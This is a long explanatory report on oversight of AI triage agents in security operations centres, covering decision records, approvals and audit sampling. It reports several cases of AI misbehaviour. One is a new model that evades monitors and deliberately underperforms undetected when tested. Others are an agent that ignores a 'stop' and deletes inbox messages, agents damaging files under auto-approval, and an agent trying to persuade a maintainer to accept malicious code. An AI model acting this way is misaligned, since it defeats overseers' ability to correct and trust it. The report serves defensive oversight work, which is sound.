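| Facts and sources | The account signed in with the correct password from an address it had not used before (alert). Over the previous 90 days it signed in only in working hours, from two familiar addresses (line 1). The mailbox has a rule that forwards messages containing "invoice" to an outside address (line 2). |
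| Searches that found nothing | Mail activity from 02:14: 0 records (line 3). The log was complete only up to 01:43, so it is unknown whether mail has left the account, and who created the rule. Repeat at 03:03, when the log should reach 02:23. |
| Best rival explanation | The employee is travelling and created the rule. The correct password fits this. Nobody has checked the employee's travel plans or who owns the outside address. |
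| What would reverse the decision | The employee confirms by phone having signed in and created the rule. |
| Confidence | High that the sign-in and the rule are real. Moderate that an intruder is responsible. No estimate of whether mail has left. |
| Action and authority | Disable the finance account. The agent can only propose this. The analyst on duty decides, and has not yet answered. |

The facts field should state no more than the cited line shows. Line 2 shows that a forwarding rule existed at 02:22. The mail activity log, which had not yet arrived, records when the rule was created and which account or session created it. Writing "The intruder created a rule" would have been a guess, even though it later proved right.

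The record needs a separate confidence entry for each claim because a single number for the whole case doesn't show which part is uncertain. The number may also be wrong, as when AIDA's Strategist assigned a confidence of 0.95 to an alert that the Judge correctly closed. The reversal field specifies a phone call because an intruder with access to the mailbox could answer an email.

When the delayed log data arrives, the analyst should add a new dated entry and leave the first one unchanged, so that anyone who later reviews the approval can see what the approver saw.

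### The same case, recorded badly

A poor record of the same case might read:

> An intruder signed in to the finance account at 02:14 from a suspicious address and created a mail rule to steal invoices. A review of mail activity found no evidence that mail had left the account. Confidence is 95%. The recommended action is to disable the account.

This version is shorter, easier to read and recommends the same action, but it omits a fact that the longer record includes, which is that the log stopped at 01:43, half an hour before the sign-in. The second sentence is literally true, but "a review of mail activity" suggests that there was activity to review, so the analyst has no reason to repeat the search.

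An agent could follow a published template and still produce the poor version. *AI Explainability Standards*, an online guide for SOCs, has a triage template with lines for the decision, confidence, key evidence, protocols applied and next steps. The template has no lines for searches that found nothing, how complete a source is, a rival explanation, or what would reverse the decision. It also has none for conflicting data or assumptions, though the guide advises noting both elsewhere in its text.

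The guide proposes measuring how long an analyst takes to understand an explanation. The poor record would probably do better on that measure. A second measure, a score from 1 to 5, covers clarity, accuracy and completeness, but a reviewer who reads only the record cannot tell that the mail log was late.

### Whether the stated reason decided the verdict

Even the good record doesn't establish why the agent escalated. It cites the forwarding rule, but the agent may have escalated because the account belonged to the finance department, and might have done so without the rule.

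Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. When the model relies on the hint, they check whether its written reasoning mentions it. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that the reasoning mentioned such hints in fewer than 20% of the cases where models used them, according to *Mind the GAP* (2026). *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that other studies found models trained to reason to be more faithful than other models, but far from perfect. In a SOC, a colleague's comment on a ticket, such as "probably the backup job", could similarly influence an agent without appearing in its stated reasons.

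A reader also struggles to tell which parts of the reasoning mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after each step and had the model finish from there 50 times. They counted a step as mattering if adding it changed how often the model reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The first remark had no effect on how often it reached its original answer, while the second raised the rate from about 52% to 94%.

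Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. The more capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. A model trained for the task came close to that limit only when the original answer was wrong. The reasoning came from small models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and most of the problems were mathematical, so the figures may not apply to a large model reading security logs.

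However, Du and colleagues cite work which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. In their own data, reasoning on the hardest problems almost always had at least one step that mattered, and reasoning on easier problems had fewer. If triage follows the same pattern, which nobody has shown, written reasons will be least informative for the routine alerts that agents close by the hundred.

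An agent can also reason sensibly and then draw the wrong conclusion. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents in simulated social settings carried out the decisions they stated, but those decisions often didn't follow from their reasoning. The measured mismatch rate varied about tenfold, depending on whether software inferred the conclusion from the prose or read it from an explicit tag. A SOC should therefore have the agent enter its verdict in a fixed field.

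### OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra

Monitorability here means how well an observer can detect what a model is doing from its written reasoning. It differs from faithfulness because a model can appear faithful but be hard to monitor if it leaves out key factors, as *Lie to Me* (2026) explains.

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* stated that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, the safety document released with it, as describing a "substantial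 decrease" in monitorability.

These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors. They do not show that Astra hides its reasons in ordinary work, and OpenAI's other tests found it less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions. But six days later, OpenAI added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading a model's reasoning.

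The reasoning of future models may be even harder to read. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent its architecture set. They feared that other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. A SOC that relies on readable reasoning for its records could lose that source when it changes models.

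*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that people increasingly use written reasoning as an audit log, though such audits are unsound if the text does not reflect the computation. It adds that an attacker can steer an agent to a chosen conclusion through reasoning that looks coherent.

A decision record can avoid this problem if it is limited to showing which evidence supports the decision, which a reader can check by opening lines 1 and 2. It cannot establish that this evidence caused the model's verdict. The supporting evidence is usually enough for the person who has to approve disabling the account, because a good case for the action remains good even if the model reached its verdict another way. Someone investigating why an agent keeps making the same mistake needs to know the cause, and can use the record only to form hypotheses about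 it.

### Testing a reason by changing the facts

One way to test such a hypothesis is to change a fact and run the model again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automates this method. The software finds an unexpected answer, proposes a cause, edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour recurs.

In one case, a model misread a short program with parameters named "max" and "min", giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the error occurred in 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had misled the model.

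Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effect of each edit. They do not treat the written explanations from these investigations as ground truth, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong even when they sound convincing. None of the three tools they tried for reading a model's internal activity helped another model predict which edits would change the behaviour. *Position* (2026) describes a similar test for written reasoning, which involves changing the factors cited as decisive and checking whether the model behaves accordingly.

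A SOC could apply this to the stored sign-in trace by removing the forwarding rule from the result of search 2, giving the otherwise unchanged evidence to the same model, and requesting 30 verdicts. If the model still escalated almost every time, its verdict probably did not depend on the rule alone. The unusual sign-in might have been sufficient by itself, so the SOC should also repeat the test with only the sign-in removed, and then with both facts removed.

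The test needs the same model version and instructions as the original run, and it shows how the model tends to behave, not what happened at 02:24. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1 to $2 on each full investigation of 5 to 15 experiments. At that price, testing all 890 daily closures in the invented SOC would cost $890 to $1,780 a day, so the method is better suited to disputed cases and small samples.

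### Checks that software can run on every record

Cheaper checks compare the record with the trace. The table shows how the poor record would fare.

| Check | How to run it | Result for the poor record |
|---|---|---|
| Does each citation exist? | Software looks up every cited line in the trace for that case | Fails, because there are no citations |
| Does the record include every empty or failed search? | Software lists those searches from the trace and looks for each one in the record | Fails, because line 3 is missing |
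| Does the cited line support the statement? | Software compares times, counts and addresses, and a second model or a person checks the wording | Fails even if somebody adds the citations, because line 2 does not show who created the rule |
| Does a second reader agree? | Another model or a person receives the evidence without the verdict and decides independently | Probably passes, because the evidence does suggest a takeover |

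The first two checks need no language model. The second would catch the most dangerous omission in the sign-in case if the trace records how up to date each log was. Software can then reject any record that cites an empty result from a late log without giving the time the log stopped.

Checking the wording is harder because a model can compare "created a mail rule" with the contents of line 2 but may miss a subtle overstatement. The model should receive one statement and its cited line at a time, without the rest of the record, so that a persuasive story does not influence the result. If it finds a mismatch, the software can return the record for correction before an analyst sees it.

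The second reader should receive every search result, including those that the record does not cite. Otherwise, it will usually agree with an agent that cites only the evidence for its verdict. Even with every result, the second reader cannot weigh evidence that the agent never looked for. Two models may also make the same mistake, particularly if they come from the same developer. Agreement is therefore weak support for the verdict, but disagreement gives a person a specific reason to look at the case.

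### Grading the report as a whole

Okada and colleagues tested whether a language model could judge reports as experienced SOC staff do. They derived 11 criteria and a longer checklist from 13 published guidelines and their interviews. Several checklist items match fields in the template, such as whether the report includes the source of each piece of evidence and what the recipient still needs to confirm.

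The MESSALA system grades a report in two ways. One prompt gives a quick overall judgment on each checklist item, and another breaks the item into specific points to look for in that report. The system then combines the results into a score from 1 to 5 and written feedback.

The researchers compared these scores with 755 human checklist ratings of 40 real reports and 10 written by a language model. The highest rank correlation between MESSALA's scores and the human ones was 0.66, with GPT-4.1 mini, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. The quick prompt alone reached 0.65 with the same model, so the longer procedure barely improved the ranking, but it reduced the typical error from 1.24 points to 0.89. With the weakest model in the study, the correlation was only 0.38.

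MESSALA's advantage was clearer in a test where the researchers deliberately weakened good reports, for example by keeping a firm conclusion but removing the reasons for it.

| Feedback on 44 defective reports | MESSALA | Quick prompt alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly identified the defect | 29 | 16 |
| Partly identified it | 9 | 15 |
| Missed it | 6 | 13 |

Okada and colleagues report that MESSALA's detection rate was 86.4% including partial matches and 66% counting only clear identifications. Three experienced staff from the researchers' own company found its feedback more specific than that of the quick prompt but slightly less accurate, partly because it sometimes focused on minor issues. Grading one report cost about four cents and took just over three minutes, while feedback from a manager took more than half an hour on average.

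The system grades the report without access to the logs. It might mark down the poor sign-in record for giving no sources, but it could not detect a false claim that was well presented. All 40 real reports also concluded that the alert was benign, and the study did not test whether those conclusions were right. A high grade therefore indicates a well-argued report, but a SOC still needs to check the report against the trace.

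### How short the reasons can be

A record that cites everything would be as hard to read as the trace. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, tried to shorten the reasons to three to five bullet points. Their system, AIDR, is unrelated to AIDA.

To create training examples, a model first wrote 10 to 15 reasoning steps for an alert whose correct label the researchers knew. They estimated each step's relevance from how strongly the probability of the correct label responded to small changes in the step's numerical representation. The software then kept the steps with the most relevance for their length, until it reached a limit on tokens:

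score of a step = relevance ÷ number of tokens

Zhao and colleagues used the shortened examples to train separate models for different kinds of threat. On a test set of mixed security alerts, AIDR assigned the correct risk level 94.2% of the time and took 2.31 seconds per alert. A model trained to write 8 to 15 steps was correct 90.1% of the time and took 3.89 seconds.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of shorter reasoning. When the researchers replaced the specialised models with a single one, AIDR's accuracy fell to 88.5%, slightly below that of the model with long reasoning. The paper's figures for token use are also inconsistent. The abstract reports a 68% reduction, but the results table shows AIDR using 71% as many tokens as the longer method, a reduction of 29%.

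Zhao and colleagues say the short bulleted reasons are auditable and improve analysts' confidence, but report no test with analysts. The reasons also may not show what decided a verdict, because a base model supplied the relevance scores during training and the finished system generates new text in the same style.

The scoring method could also remove the information a reviewer most needs. Suppose the forwarding rule in the sign-in case has a relevance of 0.8 and takes 10 tokens to describe, while the late mail log has a relevance of 0.1 and takes 20. The rule scores 0.08 and the log 0.005, so the software would drop the log first. A SOC can safely limit the number of supporting facts in a record, but the limit should not apply to the field for searches that found nothing.

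## Approving and reversing containment actions

A decision record gives the analyst on duty the evidence for disabling a finance account. Before an alert arrives, the security operations center also has to write separate rules for each type of action, covering who acts, how long the agent waits for an answer, and what an approval permits.

### Four ways to divide the decision

| Arrangement | In the sign-in case | Argument for it | Main risk |
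|---|---|---|---|
| The agent recommends | The analyst reads the proposal and disables the account by hand | The agent needs no permission to change anything | The intruder keeps access until somebody finds the time |
| The agent acts after approval | The analyst approves, and software disables the account at once | A person weighs the evidence, and the action itself takes seconds | Nobody may be free to answer, or the analyst may approve without reading |
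| The agent acts unless stopped | Software warns the analyst at 02:25 and disables the account at 02:35 if nobody objects | The delay has an upper limit | Silence may only mean that nobody saw the warning |
| The agent acts and reports | Software disables the account at 02:25 and tells the analyst | It is the fastest | The employee loses access before anyone has checked |

Disabling an account should require prior approval, and the usual argument for an exception is speed. In *MCP and the Agentic SOC*, a post for the SIEM vendor Splunk, Baez argues that attackers are moving faster. He gives no figure, but cites the Hugging Face intrusion, in which the company reported thousands of actions by an autonomous agent framework. He still recommends automating well-understood, reversible actions first, and suggests that disabling a privileged account may always need a person's permission.

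The harm from waiting for approval depends on the case. The forwarding rule in the finance mailbox leaks every message that contains "invoice". Few of those arrive between 02:25 and 02:45, but by mid-morning there could be dozens. The harm from wrongly disabling an account also changes over the day, because an employee who is asleep doesn't need it. A SOC could reasonably let software disable an ordinary account at night if nobody has answered for ten minutes, but require approval during working hours.

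If the agent acts unless someone stops it, the audit trail must show that the warning reached somebody, when the deadline passed, and that nobody objected. The power to stop the action must also lie outside the agent, for example in a directory that can refuse its command, because the agent may ignore an instruction in its prompt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and carried on when she told it to stop.

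### What is known from live systems

Some products already on sale act before a person approves. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026), the vendor's agent contains high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts by itself. A launch announcement cannot show how many intruders the agent stopped or how many employees it locked out. First-hand accounts of either outcome are scarce, so there is little basis for estimating how often such products succeed or cause disruption in working SOCs. Practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) gave arguments for and against using language models to automate incident response, and some regarded automation as unavoidable given the number of alerts.

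Damage from unsupervised agents is better documented in ordinary computer work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Automatic approval contributed to the damage in 80 of them. Some users had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. The collection contains only reported cases of harm, so it doesn't show how often automatic approval goes well.

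### What an approval has to name

By itself, a click on "approve" shows only that someone pressed a button under a certain user name, not what they agreed to. The agent may afterwards disable a different account, or disable the same one again a week later.

In Zhao's constructed example, an agent emails a document to a press address after a user confirms in the chat window. The agent's log contains the confirmation, but the server that issues permissions has no record of granting permission. Since the agent's software wrote the log entry, an auditor can conclude only that the interface logged a click. If the firm's policy requires a permission that names the recipient and the attachment, the email violated the policy, whatever the user meant.

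*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an internet draft submitted in July, takes the same position. It warns that confirmations collected during a task "do not by themselves constitute authorization" (IETF, 2026). The agent has to tie each confirmation to a grant, a permission that a separate authorisation server issues and other systems can verify. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with a new version, and Zhao quotes the same sentence from that version.

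In the sign-in case, the agent could send its request to the authorisation server, which then pushes a notification to the analyst's phone. The analyst signs in there, so the agent never handles the password. If the analyst agrees, the server issues a short-lived token for this one action, and the directory checks the token before it changes anything. The draft describes such transaction tokens, which stop working if anyone alters the details of the transaction. It also acknowledges that the existing protocol for these notifications is poorly suited to agents that need confirmation mid-task.

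The approval below is an invented example. It separates how long the account stays disabled from how long the agent may use the permission, since the two are easy to confuse.

| Field | Approval for the finance account |
|---|---|
| Action | Disable sign-in and end all open sessions |
| Account | The finance account, by its unique number in the directory |
| Duration | 8 hours from the moment of disabling |
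| Evidence | The decision record of 02:25, identified by its hash |
| Requested by | The triage agent, with its version and the case number |
| Approver | The analyst on duty, signed in personally at 02:31 |
| Expiry | The permission lapses at 02:46 if nobody has used it |

If the agent tries to use this permission at 02:50, or for the payroll account, the directory rejects the request. The hash ties the approval to the version of the decision record the analyst had on screen.

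The prompt also has to describe the effect in words the approver understands. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reported cases of file damage. Users saw a command but not what it would do to their files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits anything inside that script. Similarly, an approver who reads "update user object" might not realize that the action will lock an employee out.

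A refusal needs the same precision. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, asks what "deny" means when an agent can find another way. If the analyst refuses to disable the account, an agent with access to the password tool could still lock the employee out by resetting the password. The refusal should therefore cover the effect, in this case any action that prevents the employee from signing in.

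### How often people accept wrong advice

Even a well-formed grant does not prove that the approver understood the case, as Zhao acknowledges. The best security evidence on how people judge an agent's mistakes comes from the Microsoft trial described earlier. The agent made no errors on the original emails, so Bono planted some. Each analyst's queue of 25 emails included a malicious email with a fake agent verdict of harmless and a harmless email with a fake verdict of malicious, both with a plausible justification.

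| Planted mistake | Analysts who saw the agent's verdict and made the same mistake | Analysts without AI who made the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious email labelled "not malicious" | 46% | 17% |
| A harmless email labelled "malicious" | 54% | 48% |

When the agent wrongly labeled attacks "not malicious", the share that analysts missed nearly tripled. Part of this increase reflected reasonable trust, because Bono had told analysts that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were right. When the agent wrongly labeled harmless activity malicious, the difference in analysts' error rate could easily be due to chance, and Bono concludes that analysts do not accept malicious verdicts without checking them.

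Requests for containment resemble the false accusations, and about half the analysts misjudged the harmless emails in those cases, with or without the agent. Bono had picked emails that suited a fake justification, which may have made them harder to judge than usual. Still, a reviewer who is wrong half the time provides weak protection, even if they don't defer to the software.

People sometimes refuse an agent's requests. Baez relays a case from tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately removed some safeguards. An agent used invented identities to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, and the maintainer refused.

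Results from medicine are more alarming. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust. When later ones were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

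These results don't carry over directly to a SOC. Nine of the studies collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, and four did not. The evidence was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job. Many of the other participants were online workers with no stake in the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Even an expert approver may behave more like the online workers at the end of a night shift.

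### Whether showing reasons helps

The form of an explanation seems to determine whether it exposes a mistake or makes it more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with or without advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI. When the model was wrong, they followed it in about 30% of cases, close to the rate for radiologists who saw only a diagnosis. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses chose the model's wrong first answer in 63% to 80% of cases.

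One might have expected a list of alternatives to make people more critical. However, the model was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, so each percentage is based on very few cases, and these varied between groups. Radiologists might also have misdiagnosed the harder cases even without seeing the model's output.

A one-sided argument did more harm when readers were less expert. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge AI answers, half of them wrong, to science and mathematics problems that most of the graduates could not solve.

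| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted wrong answers | Accepted correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| An argument for the answer | 58.0% | 74.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 54.0% | 75.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 67.7% |

Showing people an argument for an answer made them accept more correct answers and more wrong ones. Only showing them arguments for and against reduced their acceptance of wrong answers while raising their acceptance of correct ones by a fair amount. Each group had just 25 people and about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a seven-point difference could be due to chance.

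*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) reports the test closest to a SOC dashboard. Twelve security analysts and twelve students judged simulated alerts with four styles of explanation. They were right 65% of the time with a confidence bar alone, 71% with two or three sentences of prose, 78% with a statement of what would change the verdict, and 82% with a confidence bar and expandable reasons. Prose was the quickest to use, at 16.7 seconds per alert, but novices tended to accept it uncritically. The study can compare styles but can't show that explanations help, because no group worked without them. The sample is also small, and Rajhans works for a security vendor.

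These experiments support keeping two fields from the decision record in the approval prompt: the best rival explanation and the fact that would reverse the decision. For the finance account, the analyst would read that the employee may be travelling and that a phone call could settle it. The call is a better safeguard than any wording of the prompt because it brings in evidence the agent did not select.

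### When requests outnumber reviewers

Two reviewers who spend three minutes on each approval request can clear 40 an hour. If agents send 60 an hour, the backlog grows by 20 every hour. After an eight-hour shift, 160 requests are waiting, and a new one would wait four hours. To keep up, the reviewers would have to cut each review to two minutes, probably by no longer opening the evidence. Approval would then be a formality, even though every record would still include a name and a time.

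Delays begin well below 40 an hour, because requests come in bursts. With random arrivals and reviews that average three minutes but vary widely, standard queueing theory gives:

average wait in hours = chance that both reviewers are busy ÷ (40 − requests per hour)

| Requests an hour | Chance that both reviewers are busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 1 minute |
| 30 | 64% | 4 minutes |
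| 38 | 93% | 28 minutes |
| 60 | Rises to 100% | Keeps growing |

The invented SOC, with 15 approvals a day, is well below these limits. If a manager also required approval for its 890 daily closures, approvers would receive almost 38 requests an hour around the clock. A request to disable the finance account could then wait nearly half an hour behind requests to close alerts about antivirus updates.

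Repetition also wears reviewers down. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a reviewer who gets five requests with one who has reached the three-hundredth routine approval and is primed to keep clicking. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks meant to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. An intruder could tire a SOC's reviewers by setting off dozens of trivial alerts before the main attack.

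Showing people fewer approval prompts does not automatically make them more careful. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who were asked to approve every action let through about 40% of these excessive actions. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending and deleting. They saw 11 prompts instead of 18, yet about 60% of the excessive actions went ahead. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran.

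The participants were not analysts, and the groups' experiences differed in more than the number of prompts. Still, an "ask" rule only postpones a decision. A SOC that wants fewer approval steps has to write rules that allow or forbid specific actions outright. For example, it could always let software quarantine a single confirmed phishing message and never let it disable the payroll service account.

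Reviewers can also handle related requests together. If one phishing campaign has compromised 12 accounts, a single request can list all 12. Zhao points out that this kind of approval can still be checked if it states what it covers. A reviewer might approve one wrongly listed account along with eleven correct ones, so accounts with weaker or different evidence belong in a separate request.

The SOC can let software take short, reversible actions without approval. For example, the software could block sign-ins to the finance account for 30 minutes and seek approval only for a longer block. A mistake would then lock the employee out for half an hour. But an intruder who knows the password can return when the block ends. For a suspected takeover, the software should therefore require a new password, set after a phone call to the employee, before it restores access.

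Approvers may also want to change a request instead of accepting or refusing it. According to the Singapore Consensus, Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers both a simple confirmation and a mode that returns control to a person, who can change the parameters. For instance, the analyst could cut the requested duration from eight hours to two, and the grant would then specify two hours.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers between tasks, flagging low-quality approvals, and barring people from approving output they benefit from. A manager whose bonus depends on response times, for example, is a poor choice of approver. To spot low-quality approvals, a SOC can log which explanations the approver opened, as Rajhans advises. If someone approves an action after four seconds without opening the evidence, that approval is worth reviewing.

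### What a reversal must record

The IETF draft requires every audit log to include revocations and remedial steps, along with their cause. The cause is easy to leave out because the directory's own log records only that somebody re-enabled an account.

In the sign-in case, suppose the SOC has confirmed the takeover by morning and dealt with it. The record of the reversal might read:

| Field | Entry |
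|---|---|
| Action reversed | Disabling of the finance account at 02:31, with a link to its approval |
| Cause | Takeover confirmed and access secured; the containment was correct |
| State before containment | Account enabled, its group memberships, one forwarding rule |
| Restored | Sign-in and group memberships |
| Deliberately not restored | The forwarding rule, the old password and the old sessions |
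| Beyond repair | Any mail already forwarded, and about an hour of the employee's work |
| Authority | The shift lead approved the reversal at 10:05 |
| Check afterwards | The employee signed in at 10:10, and no new mail rule had appeared by 11:00 |

Software has to save the current state before it acts, because nobody can restore group memberships that were not recorded. It also has to keep a copy of any forwarding rule it removes, because the rule is evidence. Re-enabling an account ends part of the response, so the reversal needs its own approver.

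Withdrawing an approval is also a reversal. The draft requires systems to stop using stored permissions once they detect that somebody has revoked them. If the analyst changes her mind at 02:33, before the directory has acted, a copy of the token in the agent's memory must no longer work.

Recording why each containment was reversed lets a SOC count how many of its containments were mistakes. Without that record, an account restored after a real takeover looks the same as one the agent should never have contained, and the SOC can't judge whether the agent is reliable enough to act with less supervision.

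## Checking the alerts that were closed

Only escalated alerts are reviewed again, so a SOC knows how many false alarms its agents raise but not how many of the alerts they close were real attacks. It can find out only by re-checking closed alerts or by testing the agents on known attacks.

### Accuracy figures that do not count misses

Elastic reports that its agents' verdicts are now correct 92% of the time, up from 60%. It compares each verdict with the reason an analyst selected when closing the case. But the analyst has usually seen the verdict by then, and can press a Slack button marked "Close Case: AI Correct", which fills in the notes and closes the case. If the analyst presses it without looking further, a wrong verdict counts as correct.

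Elastic attributes the improvement to giving the agents more context, including how analysts closed cases from the same rule over the past 30 days. The prompt instructs one agent to treat the analyst's reason as the truth. An agent with this history should better predict analysts' decisions, including their mistakes, and a wrongly closed attack can lead it to close the next one.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that Intezer, a vendor, claims 98% verdict accuracy across 25 million alerts, with fewer than 2% escalated. A 2% error rate would mean 500,000 wrong verdicts, and the accuracy figure does not show how many of those alerts were attacks.

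Intezer also used this dataset to argue against leaving low-priority alerts unread. *Ignored low-priority alerts fuel real enterprise breaches* (Williams, 2026) reports Intezer's finding that nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began as alerts that security tools had labelled low-severity or informational. Intezer puts this at about 50 threats per organisation a year. These figures would imply about 5,000 confirmed incidents a year at a typical organisation, so Intezer probably counts many events that other SOCs would not call incidents.

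### How many closures to re-check

Suppose a share p of closures is wrong and a reviewer re-checks n of them, chosen at random. The chance that all n are right is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong closure, that figure has to fall to 5%, which gives:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

The last column below uses the invented SOC, where people re-check about 45 closures a day.

| Share of closures that are wrong | Re-checks needed | Time at 45 a day |
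|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 2 days |
| 1% | 299 | 1 week |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 67 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 22 months |

By the same formula, if 300 re-checks find no mistakes, the SOC can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of closures are wrong. Out of 10,000 closures, that could still mean 100 missed attack alerts. If the agents escalated 40 real attack alerts in the same period, their false-negative rate could be anywhere from zero to 71%.

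The formula also holds only if the reviewer recognises every mistake. In the Microsoft phishing trial, the miss rate was 17% for analysts without AI and 46% for those shown a false verdict. At those rates, if 0.1% of closures are wrong, finding one wrongly closed alert would take about 3,600 re-checks with the verdict hidden and 5,500 with it visible.

Some security providers borrow their sample sizes from manufacturing. *How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) describes how Expel, which runs security operations for other organizations, did this. Expel used ISO 2859-1, a standard for inspecting batches of goods. It drew 20 of about 500 daily alerts at random across the day and night shifts and compared the work on each with a check sheet. The day's work failed the check if the sample contained more than four defects. Wirespeed's *Introducing AQL for Cyber* recommends the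 same standard.

A daily sample of 20 works for common faults, such as skipped steps, which Expel's check sheet was meant to find, but it is a weak test for missed attacks. If 1% of closures were wrong, the sample would have an 18% chance of including one, and the day would pass even if it did. If analysts handled 10% of the alerts badly, the day would still pass about 96% of the time. Daily samples add up to about 7,300 re-checks a year, but a SOC can pool them only while the agent and its instructions stay the same.

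### Choosing closures that are more likely to be wrong

A SOC can find more misses with the same effort by re-checking more of the higher-risk closures. These include closures that rest on empty searches, about 18% of which were wrong in ALERT-BENCH, compared with about 9% of the rest. They also include closures that involve privileged accounts, where a miss does more damage even if it is no more likely.

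Newly silenced rules produce no alerts to sample, so the SOC can instead run the old version of each rule over its stored logs and treat each extra match as a closed alert. Dhananjeyan and U suggest reviewing an exclusion early if it is broad and an attacker without special privileges could meet its conditions, for example by renaming a program.

The software that looks for new exclusions has to compare the contents of each rule's lists. In 31% of the cases Dhananjeyan and U found, a maintainer had only added a value to an existing list, so the rule's structure had not changed.

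The following example divides 10,000 closures into two groups. The SOC would not know the numbers in the third column.

| Group | Closures | Actually wrong | 300 re-checks at random | 300 re-checks by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 1,000 | 20 | About 30 | 200 |
| The rest | 9,000 | 9 | About 270 | 100 |
| Chance of seeing at least one miss | | | 59% | 99% |

Suppose the 200 higher-risk re-checks turn up four misses and the other 100 turn up none. Dividing 4 by 300 would suggest that 1.3% of all closures are wrong, or 133 of them. That is far too high, because the sample contains so many risky cases. The SOC has to scale each group separately:

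estimated wrong closures = sum over groups of (closures in the group × misses found ÷ re-checks)

This gives an estimate of 1,000 × 4 ÷ 200 = 20 wrong closures in the higher-risk group and zero in the rest. The zero is uncertain, because a single wrong closure among those 100 re-checks would have added 90 to the total. Finding none in 100 re-checks rules out only an error rate above about 3%, so that group could still contain up to 270 wrong closures. Sampling by risk is therefore better for finding mistakes but worse for showing that there are few of them. A SOC that wants to do both has to keep re-checking ordinary closures at random for months.

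### Planted attacks

A SOC can measure the agent's false-negative rate directly by planting attacks, because it knows how many it sent. Testers, often called a red team, imitate an intruder. They might sign in to a mailbox from an unfamiliar address, add a forwarding rule, and see whether the agent escalates the alert. If the agent catches all 59 planted attacks of one kind, its false-negative rate for that kind is probably below 5%. If it misses 2 of 50, the best estimate is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%.

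The agent must not be able to recognise the test. A tool such as CLUE reads Slack messages, so it might find the testers' plans and close the alert as expected behaviour. The testers should plan outside the systems that the agent searches and use accounts that look ordinary. One manager outside the shift should know about the test so that they can stop the response before it disrupts anyone.

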